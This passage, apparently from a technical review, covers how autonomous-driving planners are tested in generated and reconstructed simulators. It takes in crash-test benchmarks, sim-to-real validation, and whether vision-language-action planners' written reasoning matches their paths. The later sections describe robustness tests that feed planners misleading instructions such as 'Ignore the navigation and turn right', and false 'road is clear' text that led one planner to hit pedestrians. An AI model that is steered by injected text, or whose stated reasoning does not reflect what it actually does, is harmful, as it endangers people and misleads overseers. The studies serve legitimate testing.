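A generator can also make dangerous driving look safe. Its training videos come mostly from careful drivers, so it has few examples of what happens when a car leaves the road. *ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) describes the futures such models produce as safe but inaccurate. If a planner steers towards the kerb, the video may show the car staying in its lane, which hides the error from the planner. Yang and colleagues added 88,000 short clips from CARLA to the training data, including some from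 a driver that chose its steering and speed at random. On Waymo recordings, this reduced the mismatch between the commanded path and the path in the video from 1.18 to 0.86, compared with 0.58 for real video. However, those recordings show careful driving, and for dangerous actions the evidence is that people preferred ReSim's videos to those of other models.

Some systems combine the two methods. NVIDIA's researchers trained a version of OmniDreams to clean up reconstructed images, and *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) gives its generator reconstructed views as a guide. This can remove blur, but whatever the generator shows on the far side of the van is still a guess.

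### NeuroNCAP: crash tests in reconstructed streets

Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, tests whether a car avoids hitting a vehicle that gets in its way. *NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark presented in 2024, adapts these tests to NeRF reconstructions of 14 nuScenes scenes. Each scenario starts about 4 seconds before the car would hit another vehicle if it held its speed and steering. The other vehicle is stationary in the car's lane, coming head-on in that lane, or crossing from the side. Each scenario runs 100 times with small changes to the other vehicle's position, heading and speed.

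A run without a collision scores 5. Otherwise the score depends on the impact speed v and the impact speed v₀ that would have resulted from doing nothing:

Score = 4 × max(0, 1 − v / v₀)

If v₀ is 10 m/s and the planner brakes enough to reduce the impact to 4 m/s, it scores 2.4.

Ljungbergh and colleagues tested UniAD and VAD with and without a correction step, which moves the finished plan away from places where the planner expects other road users to be. Of the two, only UniAD normally includes this step. They also tested a simple rule that keeps the car at a constant speed and brakes if UniAD detects something less than 2 seconds ahead.

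| Planner | Score | Collisions, stationary | Collisions, frontal | Collisions, side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD without correction | 0.73 | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% |
| UniAD with correction | 1.84 | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% |
| VAD without correction | 0.66 | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% |
| VAD with correction | 2.75 | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% |
| Braking rule | 2.65 | 9.6% | 100% | 100% |

Without correction, UniAD hit the stationary vehicle in 88% of runs, while a rule using UniAD's detections hit it in 10%, so UniAD had usually detected the vehicle but still planned a path into it. At 5 to 15 m, UniAD detected 97% of the stationary vehicles and VAD detected all of them. Poor rendering is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of these failures.

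Planners with similar collision rates can have different scores. The braking rule and the corrected UniAD both collided in about 69% of runs on average, but the rule scored 2.65 and UniAD 1.84 because the rule hit things at lower speeds. The rule collided in every frontal and side test. It never steers, and it reacts only to vehicles already in front of the car. Some of those collisions were avoidable, since VAD with correction avoided about a quarter of the frontal ones and half of the side ones.

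NeuroNCAP leaves out pedestrians and rain because its renderer handles them badly. The other vehicle follows a fixed path and can look distorted at very close range, when the planner most needs a clear image.

### NAVSIMv2: rendering the views in advance

NAVSIMv2 reduces the computation needed for simulation by rendering the views for its second stage before the test. Cao and colleagues create these views with Gaussian splatting, at start points spaced 0.5 m apart sideways and 5 m apart along the road. The start points cover the range that the car could reach in 4 seconds by braking or accelerating at up to 4 m/s². Each recorded frame has 12 of these views on average, so the planner makes about 13 plans, including one for the frame itself, compared with 80 for an 8-second closed-loop run in nuPlan.

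In the second-stage average, a start point at distance D from the end of the planner's first plan has the weight

w = exp(−D² / (2σ²))

with σ² set to 0.1. If D is in metres, a start point 0.5 m away counts over 40 times as much as one 1 m away. One or two rendered views can therefore decide the second-stage score for a scene, and a flaw in one of them could matter a lot.

The correlation of 0.89 between this method's scores and nuPlan's closed-loop scores is good evidence for the two-stage scoring. But it does not show whether the rendered images are realistic enough, because all 83 planners were privileged, as nuPlan's simulator draws no camera images. nuPlan is also a simulator, and Cao and colleagues do not claim that their scores correlate directly with performance on real roads.

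### Realistic images and correct responses

A simulator's images can look convincing even if its world responds wrongly to the planner's actions. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes five levels of evidence for generated worlds, adapted from the procedures engineers use to approve conventional safety simulators.

| Level | What the developer has to show |
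|---|---|
| L0 | The video looks realistic |
| L1 | Different actions lead to correspondingly different videos |
| L2 | Responses match reality within stated conditions and for a stated length of time, and the simulator rejects inputs outside those limits |
| L3 | Testers can tell the simulator's failures from the planner's |
| L4 | Within the stated limits, simulated results correlate with real ones |

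A simulator must meet each level before it can qualify for the next. Results from L0 and L1 alone are not evidence about a planner's safety. A tester can treat simulation results as evidence of real-world performance only once the simulator meets L4.

Oefinger and colleagues tried the lower levels on two generators, Vista and the Epona model that Zhan and colleagues had tested as a planner. They gave each model 400 nuScenes clips and a manoeuvre to carry out, such as a left curve. A separate network then estimated the car's path from the generated video.

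| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| FVD (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| FVD variant more sensitive to motion (lower is better) | 51.6 | 86.1 |
| Videos showing the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Longest run with an average error under 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista scored slightly better on FVD, which measures video realism, but Epona followed commands better. Epona also did slightly better on a third L0 measure, which compares the paths in the videos with real ones. The difference in following commands is much larger than the path estimator's error, which averaged 0.77 m on real video. Choosing a simulator by FVD alone would have meant choosing Vista, even though it was worse at showing the results of the planner's actions.

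Even Epona stayed within 1.8 m (half the width of a US lane) of the commanded path for only 3.2 seconds on average, while NeuroNCAP scenarios start about 4 seconds before the collision. Oefinger and colleagues also compared the paths with the commands rather than with a real car's measured motion, so neither model met L2.

OmniDreams should follow commands better, because AlpaSim calculates the car's position and redraws the lanes for every frame. NVIDIA's researchers ran an object detector on the generated video to check whether vehicles appeared where they should. The detector scored 0.40 out of 1, but without the same detector's score on the real clips, it is hard to tell how many vehicles the generator failed to reproduce.

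### The same planner on real and rendered images

A more direct check is to give a planner the real and rendered versions of the same view. Ljungbergh and colleagues did this on the full recordings used to build their scenarios. UniAD's displacement error after 3 seconds rose from 1.16 m with real views to 1.24 m with rendered ones, and VAD's rose from 1.01 m to 1.16 m.

*DecoupleGS* (2026) compares several simulators in this way, including the reconstruction-based HUGSIM and RealEngine. UniAD's average displacement error was 0.76 m on real images, 0.82 m on DecoupleGS images, 0.94 m on HUGSIM images and 1.15 m on RealEngine images. UniAD's smallest time to collision fell from 3.5 seconds on real images to 2.8 in HUGSIM and 2.4 in RealEngine, so those two simulators made its plans look more dangerous. The comparison comes from DecoupleGS's developers, who may have tuned their own system more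 carefully than the others.

*DecoupleGS* reports closed-loop driving scores of 0.88 in its own simulator and 0.68 in RealEngine. This gap is larger than many of the differences between planners that researchers try to explain. Without a matching drive on a real road, researchers cannot tell which score is closer to real-world performance.

For NAVSIMv2, Cao and colleagues tested the camera-only planner LTF on the original first-stage views and on re-rendered copies. Its map of the surroundings got worse on the copies (from 46.0 to 37.6 on a scale of 0 to 100), but its EPDMS fell only from 62.3 to 61.0. They concluded that the rendered images keep the information needed for planning. Alternatively, LTF's score on these scenes may not depend much on what it perceives, which would fit the memory-based results on this benchmark. Repeating the comparison only in scenes where the planner has to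 react to another road user would help distinguish the two explanations.

These checks compare average errors or scores, so opposite changes can cancel out, as they did when Roelofs and colleagues deleted irrelevant road users. Measuring the distance between the two plans for each view would avoid this. The checks also use views from the recorded path, where reconstruction works best. To test views farther away, researchers could record the same road from two lanes, reconstruct it from one recording and compare the result with images from the other.

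### Traffic that the simulator does not fully control

Other road users can also behave unrealistically. Learned traffic models are usually trained and evaluated in competitions while controlling every vehicle in a scene, but in a planner test the planner controls one of them. *Beyond Simulation* (Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of this change on 4,393 Waymo recordings, first with the model controlling every road user, then with the ego vehicle repeating its recorded movements and the model controlling the rest.

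In one scene, the model drove every car through a junction without stopping. The real driver had stopped for a yellow light, and when the ego vehicle did the same, the simulated car behind ran into it. A planner test could count this collision against the planner. A planner trained in such a simulator might also learn not to stop.

The traffic became clearly less realistic in 35.6% of scenes for the model GUMP, 16.7% for TrafficBots and 0.6% for SMART. The standard realism score did not reveal this problem, because GUMP scored higher than TrafficBots (0.702 against 0.662). GUMP and TrafficBots had learned by controlling every vehicle together, while SMART had learned from recorded movements that it could not influence. Hagedorn and colleagues used SMART to replace nuPlan's rule-based traffic, so its low rate makes their results easier to trust.

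Schofield and colleagues then retrained TrafficBots with a 10% chance that each vehicle would follow its recording. This cut its rate from 16.7% to 7.2% and hardly changed its realism score (0.655). But the test still used a human driver's recorded movements, and a planner that drives less like a human might cause the simulated vehicles to make mistakes more often.

Replayed traffic has a different problem, because a replayed car cannot brake to avoid the planner's car. NVIDIA's researchers report that Alpamayo 1.5, a VLA, had a collision in 6.9% of 574 reconstructed scenes in AlpaSim, and a rear collision in 5.3%. In the AlpaSim tests in *Lao Siji* (2026), the other vehicles replay their recordings. If they also did so in NVIDIA's tests, some of the rear collisions may have happened only because the car behind could not react.

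### What OmniDreams' agreement on ranking shows

NVIDIA's researchers tested OmniDreams against NuRec, the company's reconstruction-based simulator. They ran four planners for 20 seconds in each of 501 scenes and changed only the source of the images. The planners were a model derived from OmniDreams and three versions of Alpamayo 1.5, with four cameras, two cameras and one camera. The planners ranked in that order in both simulators by total collisions and road departures. The researchers call this direct evidence that OmniDreams is "a faithful proxy of the real world".

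The result shows that OmniDreams preserved a large difference between planners in scenes like these. It is weaker evidence about the real world, because NuRec is also a simulator. The researchers argue that NuRec is a good substitute near the recorded path, and they counted incidents only within 4 m of it. But this rule doesn't count a crash that happens after a planner swerves 5 m off the path. The test also provides little evidence about views far from the recorded path, where OmniDreams is supposed to be better than NuRec. For those views, the researchers compared only video realism, using FVD.

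The ranking was also easy to reproduce. Three of the four planners are the same model with fewer and fewer cameras, so almost any reasonable simulator should put them in the same order. A harder test would use planners with similar scores and different weaknesses.

A simulator can rank planners correctly and still get their failure rates badly wrong. Suppose four planners would really hit a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van in 2%, 4%, 6% and 8% of cases. If the generator fails to show the pedestrian in one run out of ten, and every planner hits the pedestrian in those runs, the simulated rates are 11.8%, 13.6%, 15.4% and 17.2%. The order is right, but the best planner's simulated rate is almost six times its real rate, and the worst planner looks only about 1.5 times as bad as the best when it is really four times as bad.

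An ordinary set of scenes is unlikely to reveal an error like this. If a type of hazard appears once in 10,000 scenes, a random sample of 501 has about a 95% chance of containing no examples. The generator's training data would also contain few examples, so its video is likely to be least reliable in the scenes that testers most want to generate. NVIDIA made both simulators and all four planners, so an independent test with other planners would be more convincing.

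### Comparisons with real vehicles

Few studies have run the same planners in a simulator and on a real road. *DriveE2E* gives two reasons: other road users never repeat their movements exactly, and installing a research model in a car with different cameras and controls takes a lot of engineering.

Xiaomi has compared six versions of its planner in its generated world and in real vehicles. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* reports that both tests ranked the versions in the same order for two types of error, dangerous lane changes and late braking, with correlations of −0.88 and −0.84. The negative signs are unexplained, but one measure may count good outcomes and the other bad ones.

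This is the kind of evidence that L4 requires, and it is stronger than agreement between two simulators. But with only six versions, the 95% confidence intervals for the strength of the two correlations are wide, running from about 0.24 to 0.99 and from 0.09 to 0.98 by the usual approximation. The paper presents the two errors as examples and doesn't report how the others compared. It also gives no failure rates, so the simulator could correctly show which version brakes late most often but still give the wrong rate.

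Xiaomi also used the generated world for training. On 1,000 test scenes in the same simulator, the retrained planner had a collision rate of 0.4%, compared with 1.2% for the best planner without this training. That difference is about eight collisions, and some of it could come from the planner learning the simulator's quirks. Road tests of the planner before and after retraining would show how much of the improvement carries over to real driving.

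*Keep or Roll Back?* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of ReCogDrive, a VLA with a high NAVSIM score, from before and after the reinforcement learning that had improved its simulated score. Both versions drove a full-size electric van along a 144 m route with a left curve, at no more than 4 m/s. They ran in pairs, one straight after the other in random order, and the safety driver didn't know which version was driving. The score was the share of the route completed before someone had to intervene or the van got stuck.

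The reinforced version got further in all six pairs. If the two versions were equally good, there would be only a 1 in 64 chance of this, so the simulator probably ranked them correctly on this curve. However, neither version completed the route, so a high NAVSIM score did not mean that the planner could get a van round a bend at about 14 km/h. Some of the difficulty may have come from the unfamiliar vehicle, although the researchers converted its camera images to match NAVSIM's front camera. The result also fits the many failed turns that Gao and colleagues found when planners drove for themselves.

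In a separate NAVSIM experiment, Huang and colleagues found 15 retrained planners that did worse in Boston, a city left out of the retraining. Eight of them had improved on scenes from the cities used for retraining. Agreement between simulated and real results in familiar cities may therefore not carry over to new ones.

A test track would allow more dangerous comparisons. Testers could put a soft dummy vehicle in each planner's path, as in NeuroNCAP, then repeat the test in a reconstruction of the same track. They should compare collision rates and impact speeds from the two tests, as well as the ranking of the planners.

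### Combining a few real drives with many simulated ones

A simulator can be useful even if its scores are too high or too low. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use it to improve an estimate from real driving without replacing the real tests. They measure a planner on n real drives, replay the same situations in a simulator, and then run k more situations in the simulator alone. The estimate is

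real average + β × (simulated average over the k situations − simulated average over the n situations)

where β depends on how closely the simulated results follow the real ones. Suppose that in 100 real drives the planner keeps an average minimum gap of 2.0 m from other vehicles. In simulated replays of those drives the gap is 2.4 m, and in 10,000 other simulated situations it is 2.1 m. The 100 drives were probably easier than usual, so with β at 1 the estimate becomes 2.0 + (2.1 − 2.4), or 1.7 m. The simulator's tendency to make gaps too large cancels out, as long as it is the same in both sets.

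The benefit depends on the correlation ρ between real and simulated results for the same situations. With the best choice of β, the variance of the estimate, compared with using the real drives alone, is multiplied by

1 − ρ² × k / (k + n)

With the numbers above and a correlation of 0.9, this is 0.20, so 100 real drives give an estimate as precise as about 500 would without the simulator. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.75, and the 100 drives are equivalent to only about 133. A correlation between the average scores of several planners, like Xiaomi's, cannot be used for ρ, because ρ must measure agreement from one situation to the next.

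The method works for quantities that can be measured in every drive, such as gaps or braking, but it helps much less with rare collisions. If none of the 100 real drives includes a collision, they can't show how well the simulator predicts one. Luo and colleagues say that rare, severe outcomes and known types of failure need separate tests.

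## Planners that explain themselves or take instructions in words

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) may recognise things that never appeared in their driving data, because the networks they are built on were trained on a wide range of text and images. Many also write out their reasoning before they plan. Both features could help in rare situations, but they need tests of their own, because a planner can write a correct explanation and still plan the wrong path.

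### Why language might help in rare situations

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tree that has fallen across the car's lane. A planner's driving data may contain no fallen trees, but a network with general knowledge could still recognise the tree, check that the next lane is clear and that the line between the lanes is dashed, and change lanes. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* makes a similar case for reasoning in rare situations.

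This only works if the model keeps its general knowledge after training on driving data. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 7,285 questions about nuScenes scenes, such as whether the car would still have driven on if the light had been red. Four of the driving VLAs share a language model with a general-purpose model in the test, and each scored lower than that model, by 2 to 34 percentage points. Alpamayo-1.5 had the largest gap, scoring 36.9% against 70.6%. Its score was below the 45.8% expected from guessing, and unreadable answers counted as wrong, so part of the gap may come from the format of its answers rather than from lost knowledge.

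Driving tests don't yet show a clear advantage either. SimLingo's success rate fell 24 points on *Fail2Drive*'s altered routes, and the language-based planners in *ExceptionDrive* drove into about 80% of the inserted hazards. These planners differ from the others in many ways besides language, so neither test isolates the effect of pretraining. A fairer test would be to train the same planner with and without pretraining and compare the two versions on rare scenes.

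The reasoning also has to affect the path. Foutter and colleagues call reasoning functional if it improves the driving, and faithful if it reflects how the planner chose its path. For example, if a planner says it is steering around a tree and that reasoning is faithful, it should go straight on once someone removes the tree. They compared Alpamayo's outputs on 200 samples before and after reinforcement learning. After the training, it often planned a path closer to the human driver's even where its text had not changed or had got worse, so better driving is not evidence of better reasoning.

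### Editing the planner's reasoning

A direct test is to change the text and see how far the path moves. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues at KAIST in South Korea ran this test on four VLAs in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (October 2026). They tested AutoVLA and ORION on 799 nuScenes scenes from the DriveLM dataset, and Alpamayo-R1, Alpamayo-1.5 and AutoVLA on 349 driving events from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV dataset.

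The researchers kept the images and motion history the same and edited the planner's text before the planner produced a path. Three of the five edits changed the driving decision by rewriting it with a language model, negating it with a template, or copying in a decision from another scene. The other two removed the meaning by deleting the text or replacing it with filler such as dots.

Even a harmless change of wording can move the path a little, so Manalu and colleagues also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning. If D is the average distance between two paths, then

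effect of an edit = D(edited text, original text) − D(paraphrase, original text)

If a rewritten decision moves the path by 0.9 m and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 m, the effect is 0.6 m. For comparison, the researchers blanked each planner's cameras, which moved its path by 2.4 to 3.3 m on average. The table gives each effect as a percentage of that distance.

| Planner and dataset | Text deleted | Filler | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision from another scene |
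|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 8% | −1% | 4% | 1% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 17% | 10% | 1% | 4% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 1% | 15% | 3% | 2% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0% | 3% | 19% | 18% | 14% |

AutoVLA and ORION responded more when their text was deleted than when its meaning was changed. Only Alpamayo-1.5 responded clearly to all three changes of meaning. But deleting its text moved the path no more than paraphrasing the text did, so in most of these scenes it would have planned much the same path without writing anything.

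Manalu and colleagues describe the link between reasoning and action as weak, but an effect 14% to 19% as large as that of a crude change like blanking the cameras is not negligible. The rewritten decisions moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path 2.1 m more than a paraphrase did, which could put the car in the wrong lane. The measure doesn't show whether the path moved in the direction the new text called for.

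A small response to edited text can also be safer. In one scene, the planner had written that it would nudge left because a stopped truck was blocking the right side. The edit swapped left and right, so following the new text would have meant steering towards the truck.

### Removing the object named in the text

The KAIST researchers then edited the images instead of the text. They chose scenes in which the planner's reasoning named a removable object, such as a stopped truck, and erased that object from every camera view. The planner then wrote new reasoning and planned a new path.

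To choose a removal tool, the researchers sampled 100 edited outputs from three candidates. Five people rated them from 1 to 5 on four questions: whether the edited frame looked realistic by itself, whether the object was gone, whether its shadows and reflections were gone, and whether the rest of the scene was intact. ObjectClear averaged 4.61, compared with 3.65 for RORem and 3.40 for DiffuEraser. Its lead was largest on shadows and reflections, which matter because a red glow on the road can reveal a removed car. The researchers also checked the final edits and discarded those with visible traces of the object. This left 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

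After the removal, none of the planners' new text referred to the object as if it were still there. But the path did not always follow the new text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from "nudge right" because of a stopped truck to "nudge left" because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed about the same. The study gives examples of such mismatches but not their frequency.

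The recorded motion history may explain some of the mismatches, as in *ExceptionDrive*. If the original driver had already begun to move right, the planner still received that movement as input after the truck was gone.

### Checking left and right

Manalu and colleagues also checked unedited outputs. For every scene in which the planner's text said it would go left or right, they checked whether the path ended on that side. On DriveLM, AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202 scenes. On PhysicalAI-AV, Alpamayo-1.5's path matched in only 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, both close to chance. The choice of dataset does not seem to explain the gap, since AutoVLA's path matched in 66 of 74 scenes on PhysicalAI-AV.

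The kind of manoeuvre may matter more. AutoVLA's "left" and "right" paths on DriveLM ended a median of 7 m apart, which suggests that many were turns. The quoted examples from Alpamayo-1.5 are small nudges around an obstacle, and the side on which a path ends is a poor measure of a nudge because the car may return to the middle of its lane before the path ends. The road may also bend, and a car that follows a bend of radius R for a distance s ends up about s²/(2R) to the side of its original heading. At 10 m/s, Alpamayo-1.5's 6.4-second path covers 64 m, so a gentle bend with a radius of 1 km moves its end by 2 m, more than many nudges.

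*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes a real case in which a planner's path matched its explanation when measured relative to the lane, but not relative to the car's original heading. Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would nudge left because of a bin in its lane. The lane curved right, so the path ended 6.6 m to the right of the original heading, but the car moved from 0.96 m right of the lane's centre to 0.54 m left of it.

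Yu and colleagues collected 150 pairs of text and path that Alpamayo-1.5 produced in simulation and labelled them by hand. They set aside 50 in which the text was unreliable, usually because it misdescribed the scene. In 74 of the other 100, the path carried out the manoeuvre in the text. That figure includes braking and lane keeping, so it is not directly comparable with 71 of 155, but it suggests that the lower figure exaggerates the problem. The text was less reliable for less routine driving. It was reliable in 61 of 75 cases of lane keeping but only 16 of 42 lane changes.

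A mismatch between a path and its text is still a useful warning. The path was unsafe in 7 of the 26 mismatched pairs and in 2 of the 74 matched ones. But a match doesn't guarantee safety. In a separate set of 15 unsafe paths, mostly from a search of hazardous scenes, five matched their text.

### Text that agrees with the path without affecting it

AutoVLA's paths matched the direction described in its text, but most changes to the text's meaning had little effect on the paths. One likely reason is that AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction. If the instruction is to turn left, the planner can write "left" and plan a left turn without either output depending on the other.

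Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, found a similar pattern in ORION. In CARLA, its stated intention to speed up or slow down agreed with its action in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the situation and distance. The researchers then inserted text that ORION had produced while braking into a scenario with an empty road. The inserted text shortened the planned path regardless of its meaning, by 0.44 m on average for the original words, 0.43 m for the same words in random order, and 0.85 m for one repeated word, "depicts".

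Alpamayo-1.5 had lower agreement in several situations, but it did respond to the meaning of inserted text. Text about a pedestrian shortened its planned path over the next 2 seconds by 0.35 m, and text telling it to accelerate lengthened the path by 0.08 m. These changes are small in a single plan but add up as the planner drives. After 5.9 seconds of repeated pedestrian text, the car was 15 m behind where it would otherwise have been.

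A planner that acts on its text can also act on mistakes in it. Nguyen and colleagues tested Alpamayo-1.5 in the CARLA simulator by placing an obstacle in the road and inserting text saying that the way was clear. The car always stopped without the false text. With it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and one in the middle of the road in three of four, but it still stopped every time for a car blocking the lane. Alpamayo-1.5 learned from real images, so CARLA's graphics may have made it rely on the text more than it would on a real road.

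### The decoupling hypothesis

A year before the KAIST study, Song, Huai and colleagues proposed in *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) that the reasoning in such planners is a by-product of training and does not determine the plan. They call this the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis. They wrote reasoning for about 50,000 nuPlan samples with the help of GPT-4.1, then trained versions of one vision-language model, each with different information. The table gives each version's nuPlan score over 3 seconds. "Motion and route" means the car's current state, past positions and navigation goal, supplied as text.

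| Version | Open loop | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| Images, motion and route; writes reasoning | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| Images, motion and route; no reasoning | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| Motion and route only; no reasoning | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Images only; writes reasoning | 54.6 | 79.2 |
| First version, with its decision replaced by an incompatible one | 92.4 | 92.2 |

Neither training the planner to write reasoning nor giving it images made a difference to its score. Reinforcement learning did not help either, and the first version scored 91.7 in closed loop after it. When Song and colleagues mirrored the sideways part of the car's past motion, the planner's path switched sides, but its written reasoning still supported the original direction.

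The first four rows compare separately trained planners. These comparisons can show whether learning to reason raises the average score, but not whether a particular planner uses its text, since two planners can reach the same score in different ways. The last row changes the text of a fixed planner, although Manalu and colleagues describe the earlier work as if it had only compared training conditions. It is still a weaker test of whether the planner uses its text than their KAIST design, because the planned path can change without affecting the score. The KAIST design measures the change in the path, but it can't show whether the reasoning improves the driving.

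Neither study provides much evidence about rare situations. On Song and colleagues' test, a planner without cameras matched the others, as the blind baselines did on nuScenes, so even a planner that used its reasoning well could not have scored much higher.

### Training the text and path to agree

Several groups have tried to strengthen the link between reasoning and action. *Alpamayo-R1* describes a reinforcement-learning reward that combines the quality of the reasoning, its consistency with the action and the quality of the path. Nguyen and colleagues found that text affected Alpamayo-1.5 three to five times as strongly as it affected the released R1 model, which they say did not have this training. They attribute the difference to reinforcement learning, and the KAIST results also suggest this. However, Nguyen and colleagues also say that Alpamayo-1.5 has a stronger base model and more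 training data, whereas Manalu and colleagues say that the two models differ only in the later training. If Nguyen and colleagues are right, the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

*WorkDrive* (2026), which deals with roadworks, rewards a planner when its stated sideways action matches the average curvature of its path. The match is easy to check automatically, but the reward could penalise a correct left nudge on a road that bends right.

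Foutter and colleagues trained a separate model, Pinocchio, to check more of a planner's reasoning: whether the description fits the images, the justification follows from the description, the decision follows from the justification, and the path fits both the decision and the justification. They then used the results of these checks as a reward to train a planner. On edited rare scenes, it was 1.6 times as responsive as a leading existing planner. This is the most relevant evidence here that better reasoning might help with rare cases, although the scenes were synthetic. The researchers also point out that a planner could pass every check and still compute its path in some way other than the reasoning it gives.

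*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) takes its training text from the internal state of a rule-based planner, so the text describes what produced the example path. A network trained on these examples could still learn to produce the text and the path separately. Because the text a planner generates is often wrong, *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) adjusts how strongly the text influences each path.

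### Changing the instructions

Some planners take their route from a person's words, so testers can vary the instructions too. In *ICR-Drive*, Hamid, Cui and Liang (2026) tested two such planners, LMDrive and BEVDriver, in CARLA, changing only the instructions and keeping each route, its weather, its traffic and the random seed fixed. For example, they replaced "Proceed ahead and make a left turn" with a paraphrase ("Just up ahead, take a left"), an ambiguous version ("Make a turn up ahead"), a noisy version containing typing errors, and a misleading version ("Ignore the navigation and turn right"). They wrote eight variants of each kind from templates. The table gives average Driving Scores.

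| Instructions | LMDrive, short routes | BEVDriver, short routes | LMDrive, full routes | BEVDriver, full routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.4 | 70.2 | 35.6 | 48.9 |
| Paraphrased | 55.5 | 61.2 | 40.8 | 43.3 |
| Ambiguous | 55.2 | 60.4 | 28.5 | 31.3 |
| Noisy | 56.0 | 69.7 | 45.1 | 42.8 |
| Misleading | 36.8 | 37.7 | 31.2 | 34.7 |

The paraphrases are the clearest invariance test because they leave the correct route unchanged and a person would easily understand them. LMDrive lost 15 points on short routes, mostly because it completed less of each route. On the full routes, it gained 5 points with paraphrases and 9 with typing errors. Hamid and colleagues take the gains as another sign that its driving depends on wording.

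Chance may also affect the scores. When GPT-4o wrote the variants instead, typing errors lowered LMDrive's full-route score by 5 points. Running the planner several times with the original instructions, as suggested for *Fail2Drive*'s source routes, would show how much the scores vary by chance.

Responses to the ambiguous and misleading instructions are harder to judge. "Make a turn up ahead" leaves out the direction, so a planner can turn the wrong way without misunderstanding the instruction. The misleading text replaces the original instruction, so a planner that obeys it fails the route. A fair test would specify in advance whose instructions the planner should follow and count asking for clarification or continuing safely as a success.

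The infraction score, where higher is better, can hide these failures. With paraphrased instructions on the full routes, BEVDriver's score rose from 0.82 to 0.96, while the share of the route it completed fell from 60% to 45%. It broke fewer rules partly because it drove less of each route.

### A correct answer about a rare scene

A correct written answer is evidence that the planner's images contained the hazard and that its language model could interpret them, but much weaker evidence that the car will avoid the hazard. Across the 13 models in *CausalDriveBench*, question accuracy and path error were almost unrelated (correlation −0.1). With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5, and comparing models cannot show how answers and driving are related within a single model.

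In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) placed stationary obstacles in Alpamayo-1.5's lane in CARLA. A simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the planner's visual features whether an obstacle was there, yet 58% of the planned paths ran into it. When they turned a stopped vehicle 8 m ahead sideways, the share of the planner's texts calling for a stop rose from 10% to 99%, but the average planned distance changed by only 0.41 m. Most plans at that range already braked almost to a stop, which left little room for a larger change.

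The planner was able to stop in time. Cercola and colleagues gave the path generator the obstacle's exact position, without retraining it, and the share of paths that hit the obstacle fell to 14.5%. In 24 closed-loop scenes where the car had to brake for a stopped vehicle, collisions fell from 13 to none. On ordinary recordings, removing the motion history changed the planned movement along the road roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras. A planner like this can describe an obstacle correctly and still keep too much of its previous speed.

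A tester could find out whether reasoning helps in a rare scene, such as a fallen tree in the road, by running the planner in closed loop with its own text, with no text, and with a correct description written by a person. The planner should have had some training without text, so that the no-text condition is not itself unfamiliar. If it avoids the tree equally often in all three conditions, its explanation may be correct but was not needed. If it succeeds only with the correct description, it can use such a description but does not reliably produce one.

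## Estimating failure rates and comparing planners

People usually want to use a limited number of test runs to judge which of two planners is safer or how often one would crash on the road. Chance can explain some differences between test results. A failure rate on test scenes is also a poor measure of road risk unless the tester knows how often such scenes occur in traffic.

### Counting the pairs that change

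On the 100 pairs of routes in *Fail2Drive*, SimLingo's success rate fell from 79.3% to 55.0%. Gerstenecker and colleagues report these averages, which do not show how many individual routes changed from a pass to a failure. Suppose one run of each route gave these counts:

| | Passed altered route | Failed altered route |
|---|---|---|
| Passed source route | 51 | 28 |
| Failed source route | 4 | 17 |

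The planner passed 79 source routes and 55 altered ones, a drop of 24 points. If b routes passed only in the source version and c only in the altered version, out of n pairs, then

drop = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

The standard error of the drop is 5.1 points, so the 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side, runs from about 14 to 34 points. If the alterations made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 28 to 4 would occur about once in 50,000 tests.

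Comparing two separate sets of 100 routes would give a standard error of 6.4 points, and reducing it to 5.1 would take about 158 routes in each set. Pairing helps because the planner gets the same result on both versions of 68 routes, and those routes cancel out. A junction that the planner always fails, for example, adds no noise to the comparison.

The counts of routes lost and gained can also distinguish planners with identical averages. In the earlier example, the planner that lost eight routes and gained none has an interval of about 3 to 13 points for its drop. The one that lost 25 and gained 17 has an interval of −5 to 21 points, so its drop could easily be chance.

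The same formula can also compare two planners on the same routes. TF++'s pass rate on the altered routes was 6 percentage points higher than SimLingo's. If TF++ alone passed 18 of 100 routes and SimLingo alone passed 12, the interval for the difference would run from −5 to 17 points, so 100 routes would be too few to say which planner was better.

### Similar scenarios and repeated runs

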